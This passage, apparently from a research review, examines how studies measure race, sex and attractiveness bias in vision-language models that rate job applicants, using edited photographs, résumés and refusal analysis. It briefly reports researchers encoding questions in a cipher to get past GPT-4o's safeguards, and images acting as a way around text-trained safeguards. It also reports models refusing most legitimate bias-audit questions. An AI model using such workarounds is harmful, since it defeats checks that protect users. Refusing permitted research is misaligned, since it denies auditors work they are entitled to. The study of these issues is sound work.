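A figure above zero does not prove bias, since answers also vary by chance. The distance between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the size of the set. If scores varied by chance along a bell curve, that distance would average about 3.1 standard deviations in a set of 10 and 4.1 in a set of 30. LLaVA-13b averaged 0.20 in sets of 10 that varied physical traits and sex, and 0.25 in sets of 30 that varied physical traits and race. Set size alone could explain the increase. Sending the model one picture repeatedly would have measured how much its answers vary by chance.

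The better evidence is which groups received the worst answers. In the sets with the largest differences, Black people were in a sixth of the pictures but received 40 to 50% of the most toxic answers, and obese people were in a fifth but received 60 to 80%. Chance cannot explain such large shares, though the scoring software may itself be biased in how it rates text that describes these groups.

The numerical ratings are more relevant to hiring. Ratings of the person's job performance or suitability as a candidate mostly showed no meaningful differences between groups, but obese people received lower ratings. GPT-4o also refused the keyword prompt 4 to 6% of the time for obese people, about five times as often as for others. A model can therefore write more offensive text about Black people without giving them lower scores, so a test of one outcome can't replace a test of the other.

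Howard and colleagues accept Kohler-Hausmann's argument that nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of that person's life the same. They reply that they are only changing a picture. That avoids the problem, but somebody still has to decide which visible features make up race, and the researchers left much of that decision to Stable Diffusion.

Newer models have superseded every model tested in these 2020 and 2024 experiments, so the scores are now more useful for judging the test methods than for judging current products.

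### How much the background matters

Many researchers still measure bias with ordinary photographs of different people. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four widely used collections and found that men and women appeared in different surroundings. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture predicted the person's sex correctly 71 to 81% of the time. The objects included clothes such as skirts, which some people would consider part of the cue and not a confound.

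The researchers then asked vision-language models questions about the person in each photograph, such as whether they were selfish or could become a teacher. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in the share of "yes" answers. Then they slightly altered the pictures and measured the bias again. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the result for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average. Lightly blurring the backgrounds in one collection changed it by 166%. Colour shifts usually had a smaller effect, and changes in brightness had very little.

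These percentages can exaggerate the problem when the original gap is small, since a gap that rises from 1 point to 2.7 has grown by 170%. But the alterations also changed which models looked least biased. In one collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects.

One advantage of matched pictures is that a difference in background cannot explain why a model judges the two people differently. The shared background can still affect the size of the gap, because a model might treat men and women alike in an office but not in a kitchen. So researchers need a variety of backgrounds even when each pair matches perfectly.

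Hirota and colleagues do not think generated pictures solve the problem, because image generators have biases of their own. They recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much the score changes after small, irrelevant edits to the pictures.

### Control and realism

Image generators handle some combinations of features much better than others, possibly because of their training pictures. When Ramesh and colleagues tried to add a headband to pictures of Indian people, 93% of the attempts passed their checks for women but only 5% did for men. A researcher who keeps only the images that pass will test unusual-looking people less often, even though real applicants include them.

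Generated pictures may also contain flaws that people cannot see but that affect a model, so human checks cannot rule them out. Howard and colleagues looked for similar bias using 4,934 real photographs, and all five open models again produced the most toxic text about Black people. This suggests that the generated pictures did not create the bias. But the real photographs were unmatched, so differences in background or clothing could have contributed to the result.

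Generated pictures give researchers more control over what differs within a pair, but less assurance that the result will hold for the images an employer's system might receive, such as webcam frames and badly cropped profile pictures, which are less tidy than generated portraits. Editing only the face in a real photograph is an attempt to keep more of both the control and the assurance.

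## Real photographs with only the face edited

Chen and colleagues (July 2026) edited real photographs so that, as far as possible, only the face changed. They named the pictures FOCUS and the questions about them REFLECT. The models still answered differently depending on the face. The preference was nearly unanimous on some questions but much weaker on the one closest to a hiring decision, where one model's preference was hard to distinguish from chance.

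### Ten versions of each photograph

The researchers chose 48 photographs by hand, eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. Nano Banana Pro, an image editor from Google, then made ten versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and five groups: White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern. The 480 pictures don't include the originals, so the test never compares an edited face with an untouched one, although some versions needed more editing than others.

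Every edit used the same written instruction, with only the target group changed. The instruction was to keep the background, camera angle, body, posture, clothing, lighting, expression and approximate age. Skin and facial features could change, as could hair and accessories where the new face would otherwise look wrong.

*From Deception to Perception* (2025), an experiment on how people judge pain from faces, changed only skin tone to alter apparent race, because new facial features might also have changed how much pain the person seemed to be in. Editing only skin tone may not fully change the race that people see. FOCUS changes more of what makes a face look Black or Asian, but this makes unintended changes more likely.

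### Did the edits change anything else?

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three tests for edited images from the formal definition of a counterfactual. A model told to change nothing should return the same picture (composition). When told to make a change, it should make it (effectiveness), and reversing the edit should bring back the original (reversibility). *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adds minimality, meaning that the edit should change nothing else.

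GPT-4o identified the intended race in 97.9% of a subset of the FOCUS pictures and the intended sex in all of them. The 97.9% figure, the best known for FOCUS, measures how effectively the edits convey race. But a face that clearly looks Black might also look older or sterner than the White version, and a high recognition rate would not reveal that.

To check minimality, Chen and colleagues compared versions of the same photograph pixel by pixel. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. This shows that the edits were concentrated on the face, but the area outside is usually much larger. If the face filled a tenth of the picture, the total change would be

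inside: 0.1 × 0.141 = 0.014

outside: 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.020.

More than half of the difference between the original and edited photographs would lie outside the face. That could be faint noise across the whole picture or a visible change to the hair or collar, and an average doesn't show which. The researchers acknowledge that hair, necklines and small parts of the background may have changed.

The researchers also used a vision-language model to label each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and 12.1% of the versions differed from the usual expression for their photograph. When the researchers dropped those versions and repeated the question about whom to approach, the groups' win rates changed by about 7 percentage points on average, but their ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). Expression therefore doesn't explain the main pattern, though three labels are too coarse to detect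 a slightly weaker smile.

They did not run a similar check on apparent age, which may matter more. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) gave generated portraits to six models and asked them to choose between words such as "competent" and "incompetent". The share of favourable answers had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across age groups, compared with 3.8 across ethnic groups and 3.0 between the sexes. Those age groups ran from young to elderly, and an editor is unlikely to change apparent age that much. But if it made one group look a few years older in most photographs, part of the measured effect of race would be an effect of age.

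Two experiments on other editors show that editing errors can differ between groups, which could confound a paired test. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, asked three editors to show people as, for example, a doctor or a cleaner, without mentioning race. AI raters found lighter skin in 62 to 71% of the results, and more often for Indian and Black people than for White people. Human raters saw the same kind of disparity but much less lightening overall, so the percentages are probably too high. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men. Neither experiment used FOCUS's instruction.

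A new face on an unchanged body can also look odd, particularly when the sex changes. To test whether this explained the results, Chen and colleagues separated the versions that kept the original person's sex from those that changed it. The gap between men and women in estimated salary was 0.112 on their scale when the sex stayed the same and 0.148 when it changed, so odd-looking combinations cannot be the only cause. However, the men and women whose sex stayed the same come from different photographs, so clothing or pose could account for some of the 0.112 gap.

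The researchers also made 120 pictures with a second editor, from OpenAI, and repeated the multiple-choice questions with three models. For Gemini, the gap between men and women went in the same direction with both editors in only half of the occupations, as expected by chance. Agreement was better for some other models and questions. With two photographs per occupation, this check is too small to show whether the editors or chance caused the disagreement.

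### Which of two people earns more?

In the first task, the models compared two versions of one photograph on income, education and whom the user would rather approach for directions. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL. Newer models have since superseded all four.

The ten groups form 45 pairings, such as White men against Black women, and each pairing has up to 48 comparisons. The table gives the better-performing group's win rate, averaged across pairings. The figures in brackets are the share of pairings in which one group won more than 90% of the time.

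| Model | Higher income | More education | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 93% (79%) | 92% (74%) | 68% (3%) |
| GPT-5 | 92% (71%) | 89% (68%) | 72% (7%) |
| Llama | 89% (63%) | 68% (1%) | 76% (21%) |
| Qwen | 88% (59%) | 75% (16%) | 79% (28%) |

The models chose men over women as having higher incomes, and their rankings of the groups were largely similar. They usually chose White men, and they chose almost every other group over Black women. When asked whom to approach, the models favored women. GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men as more educated, while the other two models showed weaker and more mixed preferences.

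These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. Suppose a model estimates one person's income at $80,000 and the other's at $79,500. If it has to name the higher earner, it will choose the first person every time, and a difference of less than 1% will look like a unanimous preference.

A bigger problem is that the instructions described an academic study of stereotypes and told the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments were socially undesirable. A model that picked the White man may have correctly described a common stereotype. The results show which stereotypes the models can reproduce from a face, but they are weak evidence of how the models would treat an applicant.

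### From a salary bracket to a salary offer

In the second task, the model saw one picture and chose the person's salary from six brackets or their education from four levels. The instructions did not mention stereotypes. All four models placed men in higher salary brackets than women on average, with the largest gap for GPT-5, and most non-White groups received lower brackets than White people. A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, gave nearly the same answer to every picture, so its small gaps are weak evidence that it treats groups equally.

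GPT-5 now favoured women on education, although it had tended to choose men when comparing two pictures. The photographs were the same, so the difference must have come from the form of the question or the instruction about stereotypes.

The third task came closest to an employer's decision. The model acted as a hiring manager, received a job title, a short biography and a portrait, and named a salary in dollars. Each occupation had 50 biographies without names or gendered pronouns, and the researchers combined every biography with all 80 portraits for that occupation. This gave 4,000 requests per occupation and 24,000 per model. (Experiments that attach photographs to full applications are a separate line of research.)

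The gaps varied in size and direction with both the model and the job. They were largest for CEOs, where some models recommended much less for non-White candidates. In other occupations, the order of the groups changed or reversed. Each p-value in the next table is the probability of differences at least this large if race or sex had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

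| Occupation | Llama: race | Llama: sex | GPT-5: race | GPT-5: sex | Gemini: race | Gemini: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.019 | 0.121 | 0.133 | 0.251 | 0.478 | 0.075 |
| Cook | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.474 | 0.698 | <0.001 | 0.007 |
| Doctor | 0.041 | 0.625 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.942 | 0.286 |
| Lawyer | <0.001 | 0.137 | 0.867 | 0.219 | 0.808 | 0.013 |
| Nurse | 0.003 | 0.143 | 0.167 | 0.661 | 0.008 | 0.988 |
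| Teacher | <0.001 | 0.355 | 0.083 | 0.601 | 0.020 | 0.123 |
| All six | <0.001 | 0.133 | 0.055 | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.082 |

Llama's recommendations differed by race in every occupation. GPT-5 had one significant result in the twelve tests for single occupations, and chance alone would produce at least one in about half of such sets. But GPT-5 had strong and consistent preferences when it had to choose who earned more, so someone who saw only that task's results would badly overestimate how much the face affected its salary offers.

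Pooling results across jobs can hide effects in individual jobs. In Gemini's results, race had a significant effect for cooks, nurses and teachers, but not when all six jobs were pooled, perhaps because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

The CEO gaps look large partly because a few extreme answers can move an average. If a model recommended $300,000 for 799 of the 800 requests with a Black face and $5 million for the other, that one answer would raise the average by nearly $5,900, or 2%. Chen and colleagues warn that averages and medians sometimes diverge for this reason.

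A salary recommendation is still not a hiring decision. The researchers respond that the three tasks cover different kinds of judgment and that the third approximates a real decision. That is reasonable for pay, but a model could recommend the same salary for everyone and still reject one group more often.

### How much of a gap comes from the rest of the picture

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had asked the same multiple-choice questions about ordinary photographs in *VISBIAS*. They searched Google Images for people of each race and sex in seven occupations and collected 700 pictures of different people, without trying to match clothes or backgrounds. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini on both sets and compared the results using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the answers about one group differ from the answers about all groups combined.

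If p is the distribution of answers for all the pictures, q the distribution for one group, and m the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ q log(q/m) + ½ Σ p log(p/m),

where Σ adds up the terms for every answer option. It is zero if the group's answers are distributed exactly like everyone's. The figures below are in thousandths.

| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
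|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every group's divergence is smaller in the controlled pictures. The figure for Black faces falls by four-fifths, from 19.4 to 3.9. That drop overstates how much of the original gap context caused, because for small differences the divergence grows with the square of the shift in answers. Suppose everyone's answers split evenly between two options. A group that splits 60–40 has a divergence of about 7 thousandths (using base-2 logarithms), and one that splits 70–30 has about 30, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. By this reasoning, the shift for Black faces fell by a factor of √(19.4/3.9)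 ≈ 2.2, so a little over half of it disappeared.

Context may not explain even all of that half. The two sets show different people, and VisBias includes basketball players and firefighters but no teachers. Some of the differences that face-only editing removes may also be part of the cue being tested. When Huang and colleagues had models describe their photographs, "hijab" was one of the words that distinguished descriptions of Middle Eastern people. A face-only edit normally doesn't add a headscarf that wasn't in the original picture. The fall from 25.8 to 2.1 could therefore be partly because the models no longer had religious dress to react to, and many people would call that reaction discrimination.

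In the experiment by Kolli and colleagues, worn-out clothes typically shifted the share of favourable answers by about 17 percentage points and business clothes by about 12, far more than the differences between ethnic groups. Part of this effect may have come from the clothing pictures showing the whole body instead of just the head and shoulders.

On education, the divergence was larger in the controlled photographs than in the uncontrolled ones for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and nearly twice as large for Black faces. A favourable setting in the uncontrolled photographs may have offset a model's unfavourable response to a face, which fixing the setting would reveal. But chance alone produces a divergence of a few thousandths in groups of this size, so it may explain the smaller changes in the table.

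### When a model refuses to answer

In the two-picture task, 19.2% of all comparisons were lost, 87% of them because of refusals. The loss rate was 13% for the income question and 9% for the education question, but 35% for the question about whom to approach. On that last question, the share of comparisons kept also differed by about 11 percentage points between racial groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusals depended mainly on the question.

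We can bound the effect of missing answers by assuming first that a group lost all the missing comparisons, then that it won them all. If 13 of 100 comparisons about income are missing and one group wins 80 of the other 87, its win rate over all 100 would be between 80% and 93%, so it is preferred either way. If 35 of 100 comparisons about whom to approach are missing and one group wins 39 of the other 65, or 60%, its true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 74%, so even the direction of the preference is uncertain. Missing answers therefore couldn't reverse the strong income results in REFLECT, but they could reverse the weaker racial preferences on the approach question.

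Huang and colleagues treated refusals as unbiased answers. GPT-4o refused all of their multiple-choice questions, even after they encoded the questions in a simple cipher to get past its safeguards. These refusals don't show how it would respond if a different wording got it to answer.

Counting refusals as clean answers can hide a difference between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested this with written questions about Americans and North Koreans. The model Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the researchers left refusals out, an AI judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.4 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.0, because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased and more of them were about North Koreans. The researchers recommend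 reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the scores of the completed answers.

Refusals can also depend on the person in a picture. In *VISTA* (2026), Liao, Deng and Ren report that Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision also refused unevenly, while the other four models refused almost nothing. The pictures were not matched, but the pattern persisted when the researchers switched from generated images to real photographs.

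Newer models can make this kind of testing impractical by refusing to answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled questions from four earlier image tests. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at least 81%. The researchers then attached a photograph as if it showed the user and asked for something unrelated, such as a short story. Refusals fell to zero, but the stories still differed by the user's apparent gender, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female users. This method avoids the data lost to refusals, but it measures how a model treats its users rather than how it judges applicants.

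### Eight photographs per occupation

Although each model answered thousands of questions, every result for an occupation is based on eight photographs. If the editor happened to make the Black version of one CEO look tired, that face would appear in hundreds of comparisons and salary requests.

Chen and colleagues tested for this by removing one photograph at a time. The direction of the gaps almost never changed, so no single picture produced the main results. They also resampled the photographs at random to see how much the estimates depended on which ones were used. In the two-picture task, the gap between men and women was clearly different from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, and the racial gap in 10. For the multiple-choice questions, the average gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations for sex and four of eight for race.

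The researchers point out that the divergence was above zero for all eight multiple-choice questions. This is weak support, because a divergence can never be negative and chance almost always pushes it above zero. They would have needed to compare each divergence with the one that appears when the group labels are shuffled at random within each photograph.

The salary p-values have a related weakness, because the calculation treats each combination of a photograph and a biography as a separate case. This gives 400 cases per occupation, but they use only eight photographs. The Urban Institute's audits, which relied on twenty men, had the same problem. Llama's racial gaps may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than a p-value below 0.001 suggests.

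Individual answers were also unstable. When the researchers flipped the pictures left to right, which should not affect the answer, the salary bracket changed for 18% of them. The differences between groups stayed about the same, so the instability is mostly noise that averages out over many pictures.

The researchers added software developers and construction labourers, using four photographs for each occupation, and again found gaps that varied with the model and the question. More biographies would not make any of these estimates much more reliable, because the main uncertainty comes from the photographs. A larger test would need many more photographs, ideally edited with more than one program.

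## Adding a photograph to an otherwise identical application

In the salary tasks with edited faces, the models saw a portrait and a short biography, whereas an employer normally has a full application. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tested what a photograph adds to an application by having models score 60,884 invented résumés with and without one. Adding the photograph usually changed the score gaps between groups by less than one point out of 100, but in one case by seven. Other experiments have found that attractive faces and office backgrounds can raise scores, and that some models respond more strongly to a picture than to the same information in words.

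### Résumés that match the population

Yu and colleagues chose five jobs: registered nurse, schoolteacher, software developer, accountant and construction labourer. For each job, they took the sex, race, age, state and education of working people aged 18 to 44 from a large Census Bureau survey. They estimated years of experience from a second survey, which follows the same households over time. As a result, if women in a job have less experience than men on average, the women in this test do too. They then drew first names to fit each person's sex and age, and surnames to fit their race.

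Each model scored every résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability. The researchers split the difference between men's and women's average scores into parts, using a hypothetical group of men with women's qualifications, names and addresses.

direct effect = average score of the imaginary men − average score of women

indirect effect = average score of real men − average score of the imaginary men

The imaginary group cancels out when the two effects are added, leaving the total gap. The indirect effect has two parts, one through education and experience and the other through name and address. The value of a qualification may depend on the applicant's name, as it seemed to in the 2004 names experiment, so the researchers calculated each part in two orders and averaged the results.

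GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, from text résumés without pictures, show why the split can be useful. Men scored only 0.03 points lower than women on average. But men's qualifications gained them 1.63 points, their names and addresses cost them 0.78, and the direct effect cost them another 0.88:

1.63 − 0.78 − 0.88 = −0.03.

In 6 of 120 combinations of model, job, trait and résumé format, opposing direct and indirect effects left no clear total gap, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have missed both effects.

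Yu and colleagues relate the parts of the gap to employment law. An employer may be able to defend the part that comes from job-related qualifications. The researchers treat the part that comes from names and addresses as unlawful and call it redlining, after the practice of denying services to minority neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that what an employer can defend depends on the law and the job. A degree the job doesn't require, for example, would be a poor defence.

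### What the photographs changed

Yu and colleagues generated a portrait to match each applicant's sex, race and age, with formal clothes and a white background. Four vision-language models then scored the résumés as images, with and without the portraits. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the direct effect was noticeably larger with the photograph. The researchers conclude that photographs make it easier for a model to detect an applicant's group and use it in the score.

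That count depends on the threshold for "noticeably", which the paper doesn't give. In the published estimates for sex, the direct effect grew in 12 of the 20 comparisons and shrank in 8. The table shows five of these comparisons, in points out of 100. Positive figures favour men.

| Model and job | Direct effect, no photograph | Direct effect, photograph | Total gap, no photograph | Total gap, photograph |
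|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, construction labourers | +0.14 | +7.36 | +0.07 | +7.16 |
| Gemini, accountants | +0.11 | +1.91 | +0.49 | +0.84 |
| GPT-4o, accountants | −1.15 | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Gemini, construction labourers | +2.96 | +0.44 | +0.56 | +0.45 |
| Gemini, teachers | +2.45 | −0.13 | +0.24 | +0.23 |

The direct effects without photographs are hard to interpret. Those résumés never state the applicant's sex, so a model has to infer it from something else, most obviously the name. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of 80 such combinations and call it direct discrimination. But their analysis treats the name as a separate path, so effects through the name shouldn't count as direct.

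The likely explanation is that the researchers sorted first names into broad groups, such as typically male, typically female and neutral, before estimating the effects. If a model responds to differences between names in the same group, the estimated direct effect can include that response. The method also has to compare men and women with the same kind of name, and few men have typically female names. For Gemini's scores for teachers without photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect is 0.35 to 4.48 points.

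The total gap is more reliable because it doesn't require the split. The résumés were the same in both rounds, so any change in the total gap must come from the photographs or from noise. The photographs shifted this gap in favor of men in 15 of 20 comparisons and in favor of non-White applicants in 17 of 20. For GPT-4o, the shift toward non-White applicants appeared in all five jobs and ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 points. The comparisons reuse the same applicants and portraits, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments.

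The seven-point gap for construction labourers appeared in only one model. It is too large to be noise, but the portraits may have differed in more than sex. The researchers did not control hairstyles or glasses, and a program's estimates of age from the faces differed from the requested age by 6.6 years on average.

### What a matched pair removes

A matched pair cannot detect disparate impact because it removes real differences between groups, such as experience. A population-based test keeps these differences, so if a model adds two points for each year of experience and the men who apply have one more year on average than the women, the test will show that men score two points higher on average because of their qualifications.

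A matched pair gives better evidence of whether the cue itself changes the score, because the researcher changes the cue directly and doesn't have to estimate how men with women's names would have scored. Yu and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a model with a deliberately planted bias, but they suggest this as a next step.

The population in *PopResume* is also not fully realistic. First names depend on sex and age but not on race, so a woman called Lakisha is no more likely to be Black than a woman of the same age called Emily. This removes the correlation between name and race that the 2004 experiment relied on. The surveys also describe people who already have these jobs, and applicants may differ from them.

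The photograph always matched the rest of the application, so the experiment doesn't show how the same résumé would fare with two different faces. Swapping the photographs between résumés would show this and produce matched pairs.

### Attractive faces and impressive offices

A photograph also shows how attractive someone is. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open vision-language models in 91 scenarios, using pictures of 462 people with and without a beauty filter, software that retouches a face. Attractiveness affected the models' decisions in 86.2% of the scenarios on average.

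In 94.8% of the relevant scenarios, the models were more likely to attribute good traits, such as trustworthiness or confidence, to the attractive version. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect improves judgments about unrelated things. The percentages are shares of scenarios and don't measure how large the effects were. A filter that smooths the skin may also make a person look younger, so part of the effect could be due to age.

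Kim and colleagues wrote résumés of medium and low quality for three jobs at an invented technology company, removed everything that identified the applicant, and added pictures showing the same person's face in 25 settings. Each model rated the applicant on ten questions, and the researchers added up the ratings.

An office picture raised GPT-4o's total by 1.9 points compared with the résumé alone, while a picture of the person cooking lowered it by 0.2. The face was the same, so the setting probably caused most of that difference. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, an open model, raised its total by between 3.5 and 5.7 points in every setting. All the faces were good-looking, so the model could have been responding to attractiveness or to having any picture at all. The experiment included no plain faces, which would have separated these two explanations.

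The same photographs affected scores differently across groups. In a comparison of three smaller models, LLaVA-OneVision 7B rated men higher than women, by about 0.1 points among Asian applicants and 0.8 points among White applicants. A Qwen model gave Black applicants the highest scores.

A picture can even affect the rating of an unrelated text. In a 2025 experiment, a researcher placed short lecture excerpts over pictures of four teachers: a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man and a White man. The researcher asked GPT-4o to rate only the excerpt, from 1 to 10. Each of four kinds of class had 1,000 excerpts, and every excerpt appeared with all four teachers.

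Of 32 comparisons by race or sex, 18 showed a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o usually gave higher ratings when the teacher was White. It favoured women as teachers of eight-year-olds and men as teachers of graduate mathematics. The largest difference was about a tenth of a point. That is far too small to matter for a single rating, but it could change the order of teachers with nearly equal scores.

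The 4,000 excerpts make the result look more general than it is, because only one face represented each group. If the White teachers happened to look friendlier, that could explain most of the racial gap. It less easily explains the results for sex, because the same four pictures produced opposite preferences in different classes.

### Why attractiveness is both a bias and a confound

Hiring a software developer for being good-looking is a bad decision whatever the applicant's race. Title VII protects race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not attractiveness. A company that wants a model to judge qualifications still has reason to test whether attractiveness affects the model's judgments.

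In a test for racial bias, attractiveness can produce a gap that has nothing to do with race. Suppose a model gives attractive applicants four extra points and ignores race. If 60% of the White portraits in the test are attractive and 45% of the Black ones are, White applicants will score higher by

4 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.6 points.

That is as large as the largest change that photographs made to any racial gap in *PopResume*.

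Researchers can control for attractiveness by having people rate the faces and matching the groups on those ratings. But the raters' ideas of beauty may favour European features, so matching may select Black faces with more European features, which would hide part of the racial bias. Matching names on social class raises the same difficulty.

Matching faces at a single level of attractiveness can also miss bias at other levels. Gulati and colleagues found biases by sex, age and race in many scenarios, and attractiveness altered these biases, especially the one by sex. Kim and colleagues used only good-looking faces, so their test could have missed a gap among plainer ones. Researchers can vary attractiveness within each group, much as Neumark recommends varying qualifications.

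### The same cue in words and in pictures

Three experiments from 2026 compared written cues with visual ones. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) turned written questions about stereotypes into pictures. *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between students with equivalent qualifications. Hirota and colleagues attached a user's photograph to an unrelated request and compared this with having the user state their sex. All three found more bias with pictures, but they measured different things, so the figures in this table can be compared only within a row.

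| Experiment | Models | Measure | Words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | 23 open models | Share of neutral answers (higher is better) | 79% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Distance from an even choice, by race | 0.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Hirota and colleagues | Two related Qwen models | Bias score for sex, from 0 to 100 | 21.4 | 27.3 |

The only correct answer to the questions in *Melange* is "unknown". One describes a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting and asks which was the secretary. In the picture version, the model is shown the two people and can answer "left", "right" or "unknown". All 23 models gave fewer neutral answers with pictures than without them. The drop averaged 29.1 percentage points and ranged from 9.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 52.5 for InternVL3.5-38B.

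A model might also answer "unknown" because it cannot make out the people, so Rezaei and colleagues asked seven models to pick out the person with the relevant trait, such as the one who looked wealthier. The models were right 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B identified the trait in 93% of cases but gave a neutral answer to only 8% of the bias questions. Counting only the pictures that a model had read correctly changed its share of neutral answers by at most about one percentage point.

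This check rules out poor visual perception as an explanation, but the two versions differ in other ways. The written answers name the characters, while the picture answers give only their positions. A question about which person in a picture is the secretary also resembles an ordinary visual question, which normally has an answer. Adding a neutral description of the scene recovered about 5 of the lost 29 points on average. The researchers did not control facial expressions or clothing, so some pictures may have contained hints that the text did not.

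Fewer neutral answers also don't translate directly into more prejudice. When the models did choose someone, the choice matched the stereotype about 85% of the time in words and 73% in pictures. Combining these averages gives a rough estimate of all the answers:

| | Words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 79% | 50% |
| **Matches the stereotype** | 18% | 36% |
| **Goes against the stereotype** | 3% | 14% |
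| **Difference between the last two** | 15 points | 22 points |

Stereotyped answers doubled, but answers against the stereotype more than quadrupled, so the net lean toward stereotypes grew by about half. The estimate is rough because the stereotype labels cover only some of the questions.

*Edu-MMBias* tests something closer to a selection decision. GPT-4o chose almost evenly between students of different races when the researchers described the students in words. With portraits, its choices were 18.7 points away from even, meaning it chose one side about 69% of the time. The distance from even also grew for family wealth (from 6.3 to 15.4 points), health (from 4.5 to 12.8) and sex (from 1.8 to 6.0), though neither figure for sex was statistically significant.

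These distances ignore direction, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment of a disadvantaged group. Most of the ten models in the wider experiment favoured students from poorer families. Li and colleagues also counted refusals as neutral choices. If GPT-4o refused more often when a description stated a student's race, that alone would have made it look fairer with written descriptions. An AI model and two human experts checked the portraits, but the researchers did not report a test like the one in *Melange* of whether GPT-4o itself recognised the groups.

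The comparison by Hirota and colleagues is the weakest of the three because it changed both the gender cue and the model. They measured how evenly the jobs, personalities and other details in the models' stories were spread between male and female users. A text-only Qwen model scored 21.4 when users wrote that they were a man or a woman, and a related vision-language model scored 27.3 when users attached a photograph. Testing the vision-language model with the written statement instead of a photograph would have separated the effect of the cue from that of the model.

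Chance also inflates their score for rare details. For each job, the score is the absolute difference between the men's and women's shares of the stories in which it appears. If a job appears in only ten stories, with five expected for each sex, chance alone produces an average score of about 25. A model that invents more unusual jobs could therefore score six points higher without being more biased.

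In Kim and colleagues' data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated applicants with hobbies described in text and with hobbies shown in pictures, and eight hobbies appeared in both forms. On average, those eight raised GPT-4o's total score by 0.16 points in text and 0.24 in pictures, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.10 and 0.90. GPT-4o's scores changed most with pictures of offices and other professional settings, which had no written counterpart. The finding that pictures affect scores more than text is therefore partly due to what the pictures showed.

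### Does safety training overlook faces?

Li and colleagues attribute their result to how developers train models to avoid bias. If most of that training uses text, a model may learn to avoid bias when a prompt mentions "a Black student" but not when a picture shows one. They describe pictures as a backdoor past the safeguards. The results in *Melange* fit this idea, since most of the larger models gave neutral answers to over 90% of the written questions but varied widely with pictures.

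But neither experiment tested this explanation. A test would need to compare the same model before and after safety training, using the same questions in both forms. Simpler explanations are also possible. The written questions behind *Melange* date from 2022 and are widely used, so models may have learned to recognise them. A portrait contains far more information than a two-word label, and a model may be responding to any of it.

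Hirota and colleagues found that safety training alone does not explain the differences between models. Google's Gemma 3 has had such training, but its 12B version scored 42.7 for sex bias in stories, higher than most of the open models whose developers report no safety training. GPT-5 scored 14.5. The researchers suggest that companies such as OpenAI are reducing bias by monitoring their models and correcting them after release, but did not test this. Telling a model not to judge people by their looks had little effect, lowering one Qwen model's score only from 27.3 to 25.2.

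When GPT-4o, the model for which Li and colleagues reported the backdoor, scored the résumés in *PopResume*, adding photographs slightly helped non-White applicants in every job. This also fits poorly with the idea that a face simply brings back prejudices that training has suppressed in text, because the photographs should then have hurt those applicants. Gaebler and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the small advantage minority applicants received in their written test. If they are right, the effect of that training may carry over to faces, at least when the model has a full résumé to judge.

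## A 2026 audit in which the form of the test mattered as much as race

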